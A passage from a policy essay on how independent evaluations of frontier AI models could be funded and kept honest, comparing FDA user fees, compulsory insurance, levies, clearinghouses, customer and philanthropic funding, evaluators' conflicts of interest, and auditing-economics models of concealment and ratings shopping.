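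This proposal undermines one argument for using civil servants, since private staff with clearances can also work with classified knowledge. But the testing would still be publicly funded, and a research centre that depends on Pentagon contracts might hesitate to contradict the Pentagon.

### Public reviewers, private money

A government can employ the reviewers and still charge the companies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done this since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. In fiscal year 2025, a company paid about $4.3 million to submit an application to sell a new drug based on new clinical data. In return, the FDA commits to deadlines for its reviews. The company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and cannot take its application to a more lenient agency.

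The US General Accounting Office (2002), in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities*, found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The FDA used the fees largely to hire reviewers, and the extra staff probably mattered more than the source of the money. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) studied reviews from 1977 to 2000 and concluded that approval times depended on staffing, whoever paid for it.

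The evidence on safety is mixed. The accounting office found that 3.10% of new drugs approved in 1985–1992 later left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3.47% of those approved in 1993–2000. The difference was small and depended on the years compared. *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals* (Frank and colleagues, 2014) followed drugs for up to 16 years and estimated that 26.7% of those approved after the act received the FDA's most serious type of warning or left the market, compared with 21.2% of those approved before it. Drugs and safety monitoring also changed over this period, so the fees may not be the cause.

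*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, it suggests that reviewers hurried to meet deadlines. A tester funded entirely by taxpayers could also hurry near the end of a 30-day window.

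Faster reviews also help patients. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs under the user-fee acts saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs that later left the market at 56,000 years of life, a deliberately extreme estimate.

The balance could be different for AI. A doctor can stop prescribing a dangerous drug, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. Also, the FDA mainly reviews trials that companies have run, so its work is closer to an audit than to CAISI's tests.

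If six frontier developers shared the $84 million cost of IFP's larger centre equally, each would pay $14 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of building a frontier model. But drug companies pay the FDA's fees because they can't sell a new drug without its approval. A developer that can decline a test would have another reason to do so if it had to pay, so fees would work only once testing was compulsory.

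Fees would also give the industry some influence. The user-fee act expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its deadlines with drug companies. The companies can press together for faster reviews, though no single company can punish the agency for rejecting its drug. Developers would probably want faster reviews from an AI agency too.

IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a foundation through which industry and philanthropists could help fund work at NIST, including CAISI's. Such gifts are riskier than compulsory fees because a developer that disliked a finding could stop giving, whereas it would still owe a fee set by law.

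### Measuring public capacity

Coverage is a better starting point than budget for judging whether public testing is adequate. Measuring it means counting how many frontier models the institutes tested before release, how many they tested without safeguards, and how often developers refused testing. Neither the UK's first-year count of 16 models nor the US count of more than 40 evaluations shows how many models the testers missed. A measure of coverage should also include models that developers use only internally.

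Governments could check whether 30 days is enough by continuing to test some models for another 60 days past the deadline. If a third of the serious problems appeared only after day 30, the window would look too short. Researchers could also compare the institutes' findings with the dangerous abilities that users and private evaluators discover in the following months. An institute that repeatedly missed what others found would need better staff, more computing power or deeper access.

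Good tests also have to affect decisions. An institute could publish its serious findings, perhaps after a delay, along with what the developer or government did about each. If officials restricted models that had tested well, or cleared ones that had tested badly, without giving a reason, hiring more testers would not solve the problem. The clearest evidence of political independence would be that the institute published a finding that embarrassed a company the government favoured, and its director was still in the job a year later.

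## The case for private evaluators paid by someone other than the developer

Government testers don't depend on fees from developers, but politicians can interfere with their work. Some reformers would therefore keep private evaluators but have someone other than the developer choose and pay them. METR, Apollo or an accounting firm could then run the same tests as now.

In an appendix on alternatives to the "auditee pays" model, Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they audit may come to favour the client, consciously or not, until audits turn into "rubber stamping". They list other possible sources of funding: insurers, a pool of money run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes or regulated sectors, and a levy on the whole industry. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because both have reason to want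 accurate audits. But there is little evidence on how well any of these arrangements works, so they recommend only more research. Two co-authors work for AIUC, an insurer that could gain if insurers paid for audits.

| Route | Where the money comes from | Who picks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | Developer, through its premium | Insurer |
| Levy or clearinghouse | Developers, through a common fund | The fund or clearinghouse |
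| Large customers | Banks, hospitals and other buyers | The buyers |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Usually the evaluator and the developer, by agreement |

None of these routes gives the evaluator access to a model, so evaluators could still fear losing it.

### How insurers would commission the checks

The insurance proposal has a precedent in accounting. After Enron collapsed, Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed "financial statement insurance". A company would insure its investors against losses from errors in its accounts, and the insurer would hire the auditor. The company would also publish its premium and the amount of cover, so investors could see how reliable a well-informed insurer thought the accounts were.

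The AI Frontiers essay against letting developers choose their certifiers, republished by the Institute for Law and AI, applies similar reasoning to AI. It proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. Under such a scheme, the law would set a minimum level of cover and the developer would ask insurers for quotes. An insurer would hire an evaluator, read the report, and then set a premium and perhaps conditions, such as better security for model weights. If the model later harmed people and a court held the developer liable, the insurer would pay up to the policy limit.

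Suppose the policy limit is $1 billion and the insurer believes the chance of a claim for the full amount is 1% a year. Its expected claims are $10 million a year, so it might charge $12 million. If the true chance is 3%, it will lose an average of $18 million a year. It would therefore gain from paying $1 million for an audit that corrected the mistake. An evaluator working for the developer has no such stake in being right, although it might lose its reputation or its licence if it is wrong.

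An insurer may also pay for safety work that no single developer would. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, whereas an insurer that covers most of the street saves money on every fire it prevents. Likewise, an insurer that covered several frontier developers could pay for a better test of whether models sabotage safety research and use it for all of those developers.

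All this assumes that courts would make developers pay for the harm they cause. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, US law generally holds an AI developer liable only if the victim can prove that it neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. In a field with few such precautions, insurers might rarely have to pay claims, and would then have little reason to pay for careful evaluations. Compulsory insurance therefore needs stricter liability. It also fits badly with Ball's liability shield, because an insurer loses nothing from claims that the law forbids.

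### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

Motor insurers set premiums using records of millions of accidents, but insurers of frontier developers have no record of AI catastrophes to use. They could infer little about how safe their clients were from a decade without a claim, just as a government could infer little about its licensed regulators from a decade without a catastrophe.

Insurers cover some rare disasters, such as major hurricanes, by modelling how they happen. For AI, such a model would have to rely on safety evaluations, which may not be good enough yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Without settled methods, an insurer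 could hire an evaluator such as METR and still not get the measurements its model needs.

Insurers are already nervous about much smaller AI risks. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked US regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, and that another insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box". The think tank CSIS blames a lack of information, arguing in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the safeguards they describe exist.

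CSIS adds that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed the verification methods they needed to discipline their clients as well as price the risk. This is discouraging because the argument for insurance assumes that insurers will pay for proper checks. A law could help, but it would have to explicitly require frontier developers to give their insurers' evaluators full access.

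AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which would let investors share the risk. The developer would set up a separate legal entity to hold the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors regular interest, but they would lose money if a defined AI catastrophe occurred. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover. The bonds would raise more money than a single insurer might risk, and their price would give the public a rough estimate of the danger. But investors would be guessing from the same evidence as insurers, and an investor with a small share of a bond would have little reason to pay for an evaluation.

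### Losses above the policy limit

Even an insurer that could estimate the chance of a catastrophe might not care enough about its size. Once the damage passes the policy limit, the insurer pays the same amount however much worse it gets. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion, and the developer could adopt either of two safety measures:

| | Measure against accidents | Measure against catastrophes |
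|---|---|---|
| Damage from one event | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Yearly chance of the event | Falls from 2% to 1% | Falls from 0.2% to 0.1% |
| Insurer's expected saving per year | $10 million | $1 million |
| Society's expected saving per year | $10 million | $100 million |

If each measure cost the developer $5 million a year, the insurer could offer a premium cut large enough to pay for the first but not the second. The developer would still be liable for the other $99 billion, up to the value of its assets. That liability would give it some reason to adopt the second measure, with or without insurance.

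The limit would affect evaluations in the same way. An insurer would want accurate tests for the accidents most likely to lead to claims, and would get much less from an expensive search for unlikely ways a model could kill millions of people. Some tests serve both purposes. For example, checking whether thieves could steal a model's weights helps prevent both small crimes and very large ones. But this overlap is coincidental, and the insurer would have no reason to look for dangers outside it.

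Trout (2024) proposes that the government indemnify developers directly against very large losses. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join the scheme and pay a fee based on their risk. The government could pay far more than a private insurer, although Trout notes that it couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either. Because officials would have to judge how dangerous each company was, the scheme would share the weaknesses of government testing, including political pressure to be lenient with favoured companies.

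Lawmakers could also make developers share liability for one another's catastrophes. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that the companies would then monitor each other and perhaps set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest US law firms have done. The insurer could hire evaluators for all its members. Each member would want strict tests of the others but easy tests of its own models, and the members might settle on easy tests for everyone. They would also have to trust the insurer to keep their secrets from one another.

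### Would insurers compete by relaxing the checks?

Compulsory insurance takes away the developer's choice of evaluator but usually leaves it a choice of insurer. Some developers would prefer an insurer that asked for one week of testing to one that asked for three months, so they could still shop for lenient audits through their choice of insurer. The insurer has a reason to be strict because its own capital is at risk, but that reason is weaker when claims are rare. If the chance of a claim is 1% a year, an underwriter who approves a lenient policy and changes jobs after five years has a 95% chance of leaving before anyone makes a claim. An insurer with little capital could also collect premiums for years and go bankrupt when a claim arrived.

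An insurer might also skip the evaluation and charge a higher premium, which would cover its own risk without making anyone safer. Suppose it asks for $30 million instead of $12 million because it knows so little about the model. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing might willingly pay the extra $18 million to keep outsiders away from its research.

Governments could respond by setting capital requirements for insurers and a minimum standard for evaluations, though officials would then have to judge the evaluations, as they would in a licensed market. A single compulsory pool covering every developer would stop developers from shopping among insurers and would benefit from safety work that helped the whole industry. It would have no competitors to keep its prices down, but for frontier AI this seems a minor drawback.

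The case for having insurers pay for evaluations is strongest for moderate, fairly common harms, such as an AI agent leaking customers' data, because insurers will see enough claims to learn from. The case for relying on them as the main source of money for evaluating catastrophic risks is much weaker.

### A levy and a neutral way to assign evaluators

A levy funds evaluations without anyone having to estimate the cost of a catastrophe. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, for example 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, that would have been about $10 million to $50 million for each top company. If an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million, a $10 million contribution could pay for ten.

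The fund would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would set the criteria for who qualifies. Assessors working with a single company would rotate after a set period. They would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated against them would face sanctions.

Developers could weaken such a fund in several ways. Contributions would be voluntary, so a company could leave after a harsh report. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund, which would give the companies some influence over its design. The formula might also miss companies that rent their computers, since rent is not normally capital spending. A law could fix the contribution and count rent, but the assessors chosen by the fund would still need a right of access.

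The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a larger role for the government. A federal clearinghouse would oversee the accreditation of private auditors and, as a neutral intermediary, assign them to audits. An opt-in industry fee would help finance the auditors. The Federation prefers this to direct testing by an independent agency because it believes recent Supreme Court decisions have eroded such agencies' independence and expertise.

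The same argument could count against the clearinghouse. If an administration can pressure federal agencies, it might also pressure the officials who assign auditors to send lenient firms to companies it favours and harsh ones to companies it dislikes. Assigning auditors at random, as researchers did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, would make this harder. But each auditor would have to be drawn from the relevant speciality, since a biosecurity expert may know little about cyberattacks, and each speciality might have only two or three qualified firms. Developers would soon know them all, and might later hire them as consultants or offer their staff jobs.

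The opt-in fee is a more basic weakness, because a developer with something to hide can stay out. Customers or insurers might start to distrust companies that don't take part, but this could take years. A compulsory fee would be better, and a legislature able to pass one could probably also require developers to accept the assigned auditor. This looks like the strongest of the four routes for catastrophic risks, because the evaluator's income would not depend on one client's approval or on an insurer's guess about rare events.

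### Payment by large customers

Large customers have money and bargaining power. Brundage told Fortune that big businesses might demand audits before they buy AI models (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). Insurers that cover those businesses against interruptions could also require audits, and so could investors.

However, a customer that demands an audit doesn't necessarily pay for it. If a bank requires a developer to get a certificate, the developer may still choose and pay the evaluator. To change the evaluator's incentives, the bank would have to hire the evaluator itself, perhaps jointly with other banks, and receive the report directly. Even then, each bank would be tempted to let the others pay.

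Customers would also ask a narrow set of questions. A hospital wants to know whether a model gives accurate answers and keeps patients' records private. It has much less reason to pay for research into whether the developer's unreleased models could escape human control, and the developer has little reason to give a hospital's evaluator access to them. Governments are a partial exception, because they buy AI and also have to deal with any catastrophe, but evaluation paid for by governments is close to public provision.

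### Philanthropy at METR and AVERI

Philanthropists already pay for much of this work. METR got its first large-scale funding through The Audacious Project, an initiative based at the conference organisation TED, and has since received money from the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and others. METR doesn't take money from AI companies and, according to its *Why donate?*, can't accept donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. It uses its free model access for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

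AVERI, which promotes auditing but doesn't intend to become a regular auditor, has looser rules. Kahn reported in January 2026 that it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of operations. Brundage lists several current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers among the donors. Five AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have offered it free credits to use their models. AVERI accepts such credits but takes no cash from frontier developers, according to TBPN's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a digest of an interview with Brundage.

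Donations let an evaluator study questions that no customer would pay for, and publish the answers for everyone. But donors can change their minds, and they may be few. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, in October 2026. Epoch AI studies trends in AI and is not mainly an evaluator, but a nonprofit evaluator could easily depend on one donor in the same way.

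Costs are also high. AVERI's target works out at about $460,000 a year per staff member, including overheads. METR's head explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with frontier developers for staff, because it needs people who might otherwise work for them.

Free evaluation also means that donors pay for a service the developer could afford. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, charges for its consulting to avoid subsidising private companies, according to *We are committed to transparency*. A levy would make developers fund evaluation without paying their evaluators directly.

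### Friends, donors and former colleagues

In September 2026, Axios reported that some White House officials and AI executives saw existing safety groups as too close to the top AI companies (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research. METR had investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

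A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and METR has said that it takes no money from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials also argued that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. The timing matters for that one investigation. Few people outside these companies have trained a frontier model, which is a good reason to employ former insiders, but it doesn't show that they should evaluate their friends.

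Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw, and that free model access is worth millions of dollars even though METR can't spend it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. By Gyges's standard, METR might fail this test too, because it needs Anthropic's cooperation to examine the company's unreleased models.

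Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Gyges suspects Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. If the $10 million was part of the $71 million METR raised in the six months to August, it made up about 14% of that total. Auditors in other fields would worry about a client that paid this share of their fees, although a donor two steps removed has much less control than a client.

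These ties could bias an evaluator in opposite directions. A friend at Anthropic might make an evaluator too gentle, while a donor who fears an AI catastrophe might prefer alarming results. The two biases may not cancel out, because the donor could affect which dangers an evaluator studies, while the friendship could affect how it words its findings about a particular company.

Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a broader version of the complaint in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, arguing that the same wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund the charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected them. METR's own policy uses a similar test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

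Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) points out a gap in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. The AEF-1 checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left or have a job offer. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet METR could still answer "No" to the checklist question about current employment.

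An evaluator can also have a financial tie to a rival of the developer it assesses. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work. Bak-Coleman found no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

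Changing who pays would leave many of these ties in place, because an insurer or a levy-funded body would hire from the same small community. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is on METR's board and was listed in January as working for AIUC. More specific rules would help. An evaluator could keep staff from assessing a company if they recently worked there, have a job offer from it or have a spouse who works there. It could also publish its donors' known stakes in AI companies. Barnes, who held OpenAI shares, went further and sold them all to reduce any real or perceived conflict of interest.

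Publishing more evidence would also help, since readers could then check a finding without trusting the person who made it. Cotra also wants evidence about risk to be public, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. But a donor can't make a developer agree to publication. Anthropic withheld confidential information from METR's November report, and White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, accepted in a letter to a parliamentary committee that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

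## How fees and client choice affect what an evaluator reports

The four positions differ most over what an evaluator will do when it finds something that its client would rather not publish. Suppose the evaluator cares only about money. It then does better to report the finding than to conceal it if

p × L > r × V

where p is the chance that someone later exposes the concealment, L is what the evaluator would lose on exposure, r is the added chance of losing the client after an adverse report, and V is the value of that client's future fees, minus the cost of earning them. L might include other clients, accreditation and damages in a lawsuit.

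In an invented example, a developer's future fees (V) are worth $6 million to an evaluator. The chance that the developer will go elsewhere is 10% after a clean report and 50% after a critical one. The difference (r) is 40 percentage points, so honesty costs the evaluator an expected $2.4 million. Concealment has a 10% chance (p) of being exposed, which would cost the evaluator $12 million (L), so its expected cost is $1.2 million. The evaluator therefore gains $1.2 million on average by keeping quiet. Doubling p or L, or halving r or V, would eliminate that gain.

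Random assignment, re-testing and long fixed contracts each change a different term. The figures below are also invented.

| Reform | What changes | Expected cost of concealing | Expected cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| Random assignment of evaluators | r falls from 40% to 5% | $1.2 million | $0.3 million |
| Re-testing a quarter of evaluations | p rises from 10% to 28% | $3.4 million | $2.4 million |
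| Five-year contract without dismissal or renewal | V falls from $6 million to $1 million | $1.2 million | $0.4 million |

Random assignment leaves r slightly above zero because the developer could still lobby to have a strict evaluator removed from the pool. It also gives evaluators less reason to perform well, since they get the same work however well they perform. The re-testing figure assumes that a second team would catch 80% of concealed findings. The $1 million left under the fixed contract is for other work the developer might offer afterwards.

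If a developer could renew its evaluator's contract, the evaluator's profit from the next contract would depend on the developer's goodwill, and the evaluator would be most tempted to please the developer just before the renewal decision. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, therefore propose that companies should hire an accounting firm for a fixed period, perhaps five years, with no power to fire it, and should then have to switch to another firm. They admit that research on compulsory rotation has had mixed results. A new firm also knows the client less well.

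For an evaluator that takes no fees from developers, such as METR, V is the value of continued access to models. This is harder to put in dollars but could matter just as much.

### Low opening fees and later profits

DeAngelo, whose definition of audit quality combines detecting a problem with reporting it, also explained where V comes from. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) describes her argument that later audits cost a firm less than the first because its auditors learn about the client as they work. Firms therefore compete for the client by bidding below cost in the first year ("low-balling") and recover the loss through later fees that exceed their costs.

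Suppose the first audit of a developer costs $1.2 million and later ones cost $0.8 million. A rival would have to learn the developer's systems from scratch, so the incumbent can charge $1 million for each of the next three audits and make $0.6 million in total. Bidders who foresee this will cut their opening fee to as little as $0.6 million. By the time the winner finds a flaw, it has already given the discount, so the discount should not affect what it reports. But the client gets its bargaining power from being able to switch auditors, which would deprive the winner of the $0.6 million in later profit.

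Chan (1999) showed that low opening bids also result from competition when audit firms specialise and face start-up costs with each client, so a low bid does not prove bad faith. Moore and colleagues cite some evidence that low-balling makes auditors more willing to go along with clients, though other studies contradict this.

DeAngelo argues that an auditor's other clients counter the bargaining power of any one client. An auditor caught cheating for one client may lose the profits it expected from the rest, which act as a "collateral bond". If an evaluator has n equally valuable clients and would lose them all if exposed, L equals n × V, and the condition simplifies to p > r/n. With r at 40%, an evaluator with 100 clients should report if the chance of exposure is above 0.4%. The threshold rises to 6.7% with six clients and 20% with two. V cancels out, so in this simple case cutting everyone's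 fees would make no difference. Arruñada's *Audit Quality* (2000) likewise treats spreading fee income over many clients as the key private safeguard.

Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much with experience of a client. For frontier AI, it seems reasonable to assume that they do, since an evaluator has to set up secure access and learn each developer's tools. A more serious problem is that the people who write a report may have much more at stake than their firm does. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) measured clients' importance by their sales, which are closely related to audit fees. At each of the big US accounting firms, the largest client accounted for less than 0.2% of all clients' sales, but within a local office the average client accounted for about 8%. Losing a big client could mean staff cuts and lower pay for partners in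 that office.

But a big client also raises L. Reynolds and Francis point out that a botched audit of a famous company damages an auditor's reputation more and can lead to far larger lawsuits. If General Motors' shareholders had sued over a 10% fall in its market value, the claim would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any of the large accounting firms. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether auditors treat their biggest clients more leniently.

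### Selling advice and paying for results

An evaluator that also sells advice to the developer has more to lose from annoying it. If the evaluator in the first example expected another $4 million of profit from helping the developer improve its safeguards, V would rise to $10 million and the expected cost of an honest report to $4 million. Moore and colleagues report that by 1999 the major accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits from services other than auditing. Defenders of selling both services argued that auditors who also advise a complicated client understand it better, which could help them detect problems even if they became less willing to report what they found.

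After Enron, US law restricted auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audit. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) makes an argument against this separation. If an auditor stays honest to protect its future profits, a rule that reduces those profits also reduces its reason to stay honest.

Selling advice to the company under audit mostly raises V, because that company can stop buying it after a critical report. Selling advice to other companies mostly raises L, because they may leave if they learn that the auditor cheated. A rule could therefore forbid evaluators to advise the developers they audit but let them advise anyone else. An accounting firm could easily comply, but a frontier AI specialist would find it much harder because its other potential customers are mostly other frontier developers.

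A contingent fee, which depends on the result, tempts the evaluator more directly. If the developer promises a $1 million bonus for a clean report, an evaluator who reports a flaw is certain to lose that sum. In the first example, the bonus raises the cost of reporting the flaw from $2.4 million to $3.4 million, so the chance of exposure would have to exceed 28%, rather than 20%, to keep the evaluator honest.

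Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to default. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a company selling an investment typically paid an agency only if the agency issued its rating, and the company could see the proposed rating before deciding whether to have it issued, according to *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010). In 2008 the three main agencies agreed with New York's attorney general that sellers would pay them upfront. Illinois and the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard already prohibit results-based pay for AI evaluators.

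Lawmakers could instead try to raise L by making evaluators liable for their mistakes. But in Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston's model in *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, greater liability for certifiers reduces outsiders' trust when organisations will buy certification at any price, as they might if the law requires it. In the same model, making the organisation itself liable for false statements strongly deters such statements and increases trust.

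### Shopping among honest evaluators

A developer can get a misleading report even if no evaluator conceals anything. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of three evaluators independently has a 20% chance of missing it. The chance that all three find it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2%, so the chance that at least one misses it and clears the model is 48.8%. By hiring all three and publishing only the most favorable report, the developer can raise its chance of a clean report from 20% to 48.8%.

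The same three evaluators' reports would be very informative if the developer had to publish them all. The last column below assumes that half of all models have such a flaw and that evaluators never report a flaw that isn't there.

| What the developer does | Chance that a flawed model gets only clean published reports | Chance that a model with only clean published reports is flawed |
|---|---|---|
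| Hires one evaluator and publishes the report | 20% | 17% |
| Hires three and publishes the best report | 48.8% | 33% |
| Hires three and publishes every report | 0.8% | 0.8% |

These figures exaggerate the effect if evaluators use similar methods. If all three missed exactly the same flaws, the chance would stay at 20% with either shopping or publishing every report. Real evaluators probably miss some, but not all, of the same flaws.

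Evaluators also differ in strictness, and a developer may need only an introductory conversation to find out which one is likely to be lenient. Bolton and colleagues quote a former president of the rating agency Moody's, who said that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on" and that investors didn't know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it. Requiring developers to publish every completed report would not reveal this shopping, but a public list of the evaluators each developer approached would reveal more of it.

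A developer may also have a legitimate reason to hire another evaluator, such as checking that it has fixed the flaw. Readers can tell whether this was the reason if each report identifies the version of the model tested and the developer also publishes the earlier criticism.

### What certification theory says about competition

Economists have reached opposite conclusions about whether competition improves certification, partly because they make different assumptions about honesty. Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) studies certifiers that discover a seller's quality and choose how much to tell buyers. It finds that a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard. Roughly, buyers are suspicious of anything without a certificate, so both excellent and mediocre sellers will pay for one, whereas detailed grades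 would drive the mediocre sellers away. *Coarse Grades* gives the example of Underwriters Laboratory, which awards pass-or-fail labels and typically keeps the exact test results confidential.

Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In frontier AI, a developer with an unusually safe model might prefer an evaluator that publishes details. But as Bolton and colleagues point out, economic models like Lizzeri's assume that certifiers commit to a disclosure rule and follow it. They leave out the possibility that a certifier hides its findings to keep a client.

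*Opacity and honest certification* (2013) observes that Lizzeri's result holds even when certifiers can be bribed, because nobody would bribe a certifier for a certificate that reveals almost nothing. However, certificates have to reveal something if producers can choose how much to invest in quality. AI developers choose how much to spend on safety, and a certificate showing only that they passed would give them little reason to exceed the minimum.

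Strausz assumes that certifiers can be dishonest. In his model, a series of producers each sell one product whose quality only they know. A certifier can discover the quality or take a bribe to certify the product as excellent. Buyers learn the true quality after purchase, and never trust a certifier again once they catch it lying. The certifier therefore compares one bribe today with the profit from all its future honest work. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, had already shown that a seller will keep its promises only if prices are far enough above costs that the future profits it would lose by cheating outweigh the gain.

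This makes competition harmful. In a simplified, invented example, a certifier can gain $4 million from one false certificate, and the market offers 30 future jobs with a profit of $200,000 each. A monopolist would lose $6 million in future profit by cheating, so it stays honest. If two certifiers share the jobs equally, each would lose only $3 million, so both would cheat. They would stay honest only if the profit on each job rose above about $267,000. Strausz concludes that certification is a natural monopoly, meaning one firm can supply it more cheaply than several.

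To stay honest, a certifier may even need to charge more than the price that maximises a monopolist's profit. When certification is expensive, more producers with decent products go without it, so buyers think better of uncertified products and a false certificate adds less to the selling price. If the best possible product is worth $100 and checking it costs nothing, a monopolist would profit most by charging $25, but honesty is easiest to sustain at about $29.

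Bolton and colleagues add ratings shopping and gullible investors. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and a rating agency gets an imperfect signal of which it is. The seller pays only for a rating it chooses to publish. Some investors understand the agency's incentives, while others take ratings at face value. If the investment defaults, investors find out whether the agency lied, and if it did, they ignore its future ratings.

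In a model of credit ratings, an agency inflates its ratings when the fee exceeds the expected cost to its reputation. Inflation is more likely when more investors are trusting, when defaults are rarer, and when the seller is large or likely to return. If agencies are equally honest whether there are one or two, having two never serves investors better, and two truthful agencies serve them worse than one because sellers can shop between them. But two honest agencies are better than one that inflates its ratings, so the model doesn't support monopoly in every case.

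Upfront payment removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings but doesn't stop sellers from hiding bad ones. Bolton and colleagues would therefore require publication of every rating a seller commissions. An agency with guaranteed pay might then do careless work, so they would also have regulators check its methods. Requiring sellers to buy ratings from both agencies in their model would also work, because it removes the incentive to inflate and the chance to shop for a better rating.

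Theory also gives some support to the developer-pays model. In *Certification in Concentrated Markets*, Stahl and Strausz (2012) argue that the seller should initiate certification, because a seller who requests a test also signals confidence in the product, while a buyer who requests one only inspects it. In their model, society is better off when the seller initiates, other things equal. Critics of the developer-pays model would reply that the evaluator's report may also change depending on who hired it.

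### Bias that evaluators do not notice

All this assumes that a dishonest evaluator knows it is being dishonest. Moore and colleagues think unconscious bias is much more common than deliberate corruption. An auditor who would prefer a certain conclusion notices the evidence for it, examines the evidence against it more critically, and sincerely believes the result.

They describe how this could build up. In the first year, an auditor accepts an accounting practice that is barely within the rules. The next year, the client goes slightly beyond the rules, and the auditor accepts this partly to justify the earlier decision. In the third year, the auditor approves a clear violation, because objecting would mean admitting two past mistakes. By the fourth, the auditor and client are covering up the violations together.

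If they are right, raising L deters auditors less than the condition implies. The formula treats a 10% chance of losing $12 million as a certain loss of $1.2 million. But people often gamble to avoid a certain loss, and an auditor who criticises a client will probably suffer immediately, while a biased report might never be exposed. Auditors who don't realise that their report is biased won't weigh the penalty at all.

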